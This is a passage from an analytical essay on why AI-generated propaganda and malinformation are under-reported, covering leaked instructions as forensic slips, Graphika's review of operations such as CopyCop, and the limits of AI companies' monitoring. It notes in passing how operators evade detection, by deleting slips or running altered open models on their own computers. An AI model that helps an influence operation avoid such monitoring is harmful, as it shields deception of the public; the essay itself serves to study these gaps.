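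The reported cases are also only the ones that somebody noticed, often because the operators were careless. If a model repeats its instructions in 1% of articles, a site that publishes 100 articles a day will leave about one such slip a day, and an investigator will soon find one. Somebody who rewrites five articles a week would leave one about every 20 weeks, and could delete it before publishing. Investigators still depend heavily on these slips. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) relies on leaked instructions and repeated text to reconstruct how an AI-driven influence campaign produced its articles.

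Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* reviewed seven well-documented influence operations, including CopyCop and Falsos Amigos, and judged their AI-made content plentiful but poor. This may be true of AI propaganda in general, but one would expect the same finding if the better operations had never been caught.

AI companies can find campaigns that outsiders miss, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but they can monitor only their own customers. An operation that runs an altered open model on its own computers, as CopyCop probably does, won't appear in their reports. If operators who want slanted or hostile material are more likely to switch to such models, company reports will increasingly describe the operators who haven't switched.

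Malinformation is probably the most under-reported kind of information disorder. A propaganda site has to attract readers and so leaves a public trail, but an organisation that pays to keep its patients' records private has a strong reason not to disclose it. Someone whose ex-partner threatens to post a photograph also has a reason to stay silent, because reporting the threat may mean telling strangers that the photograph exists.
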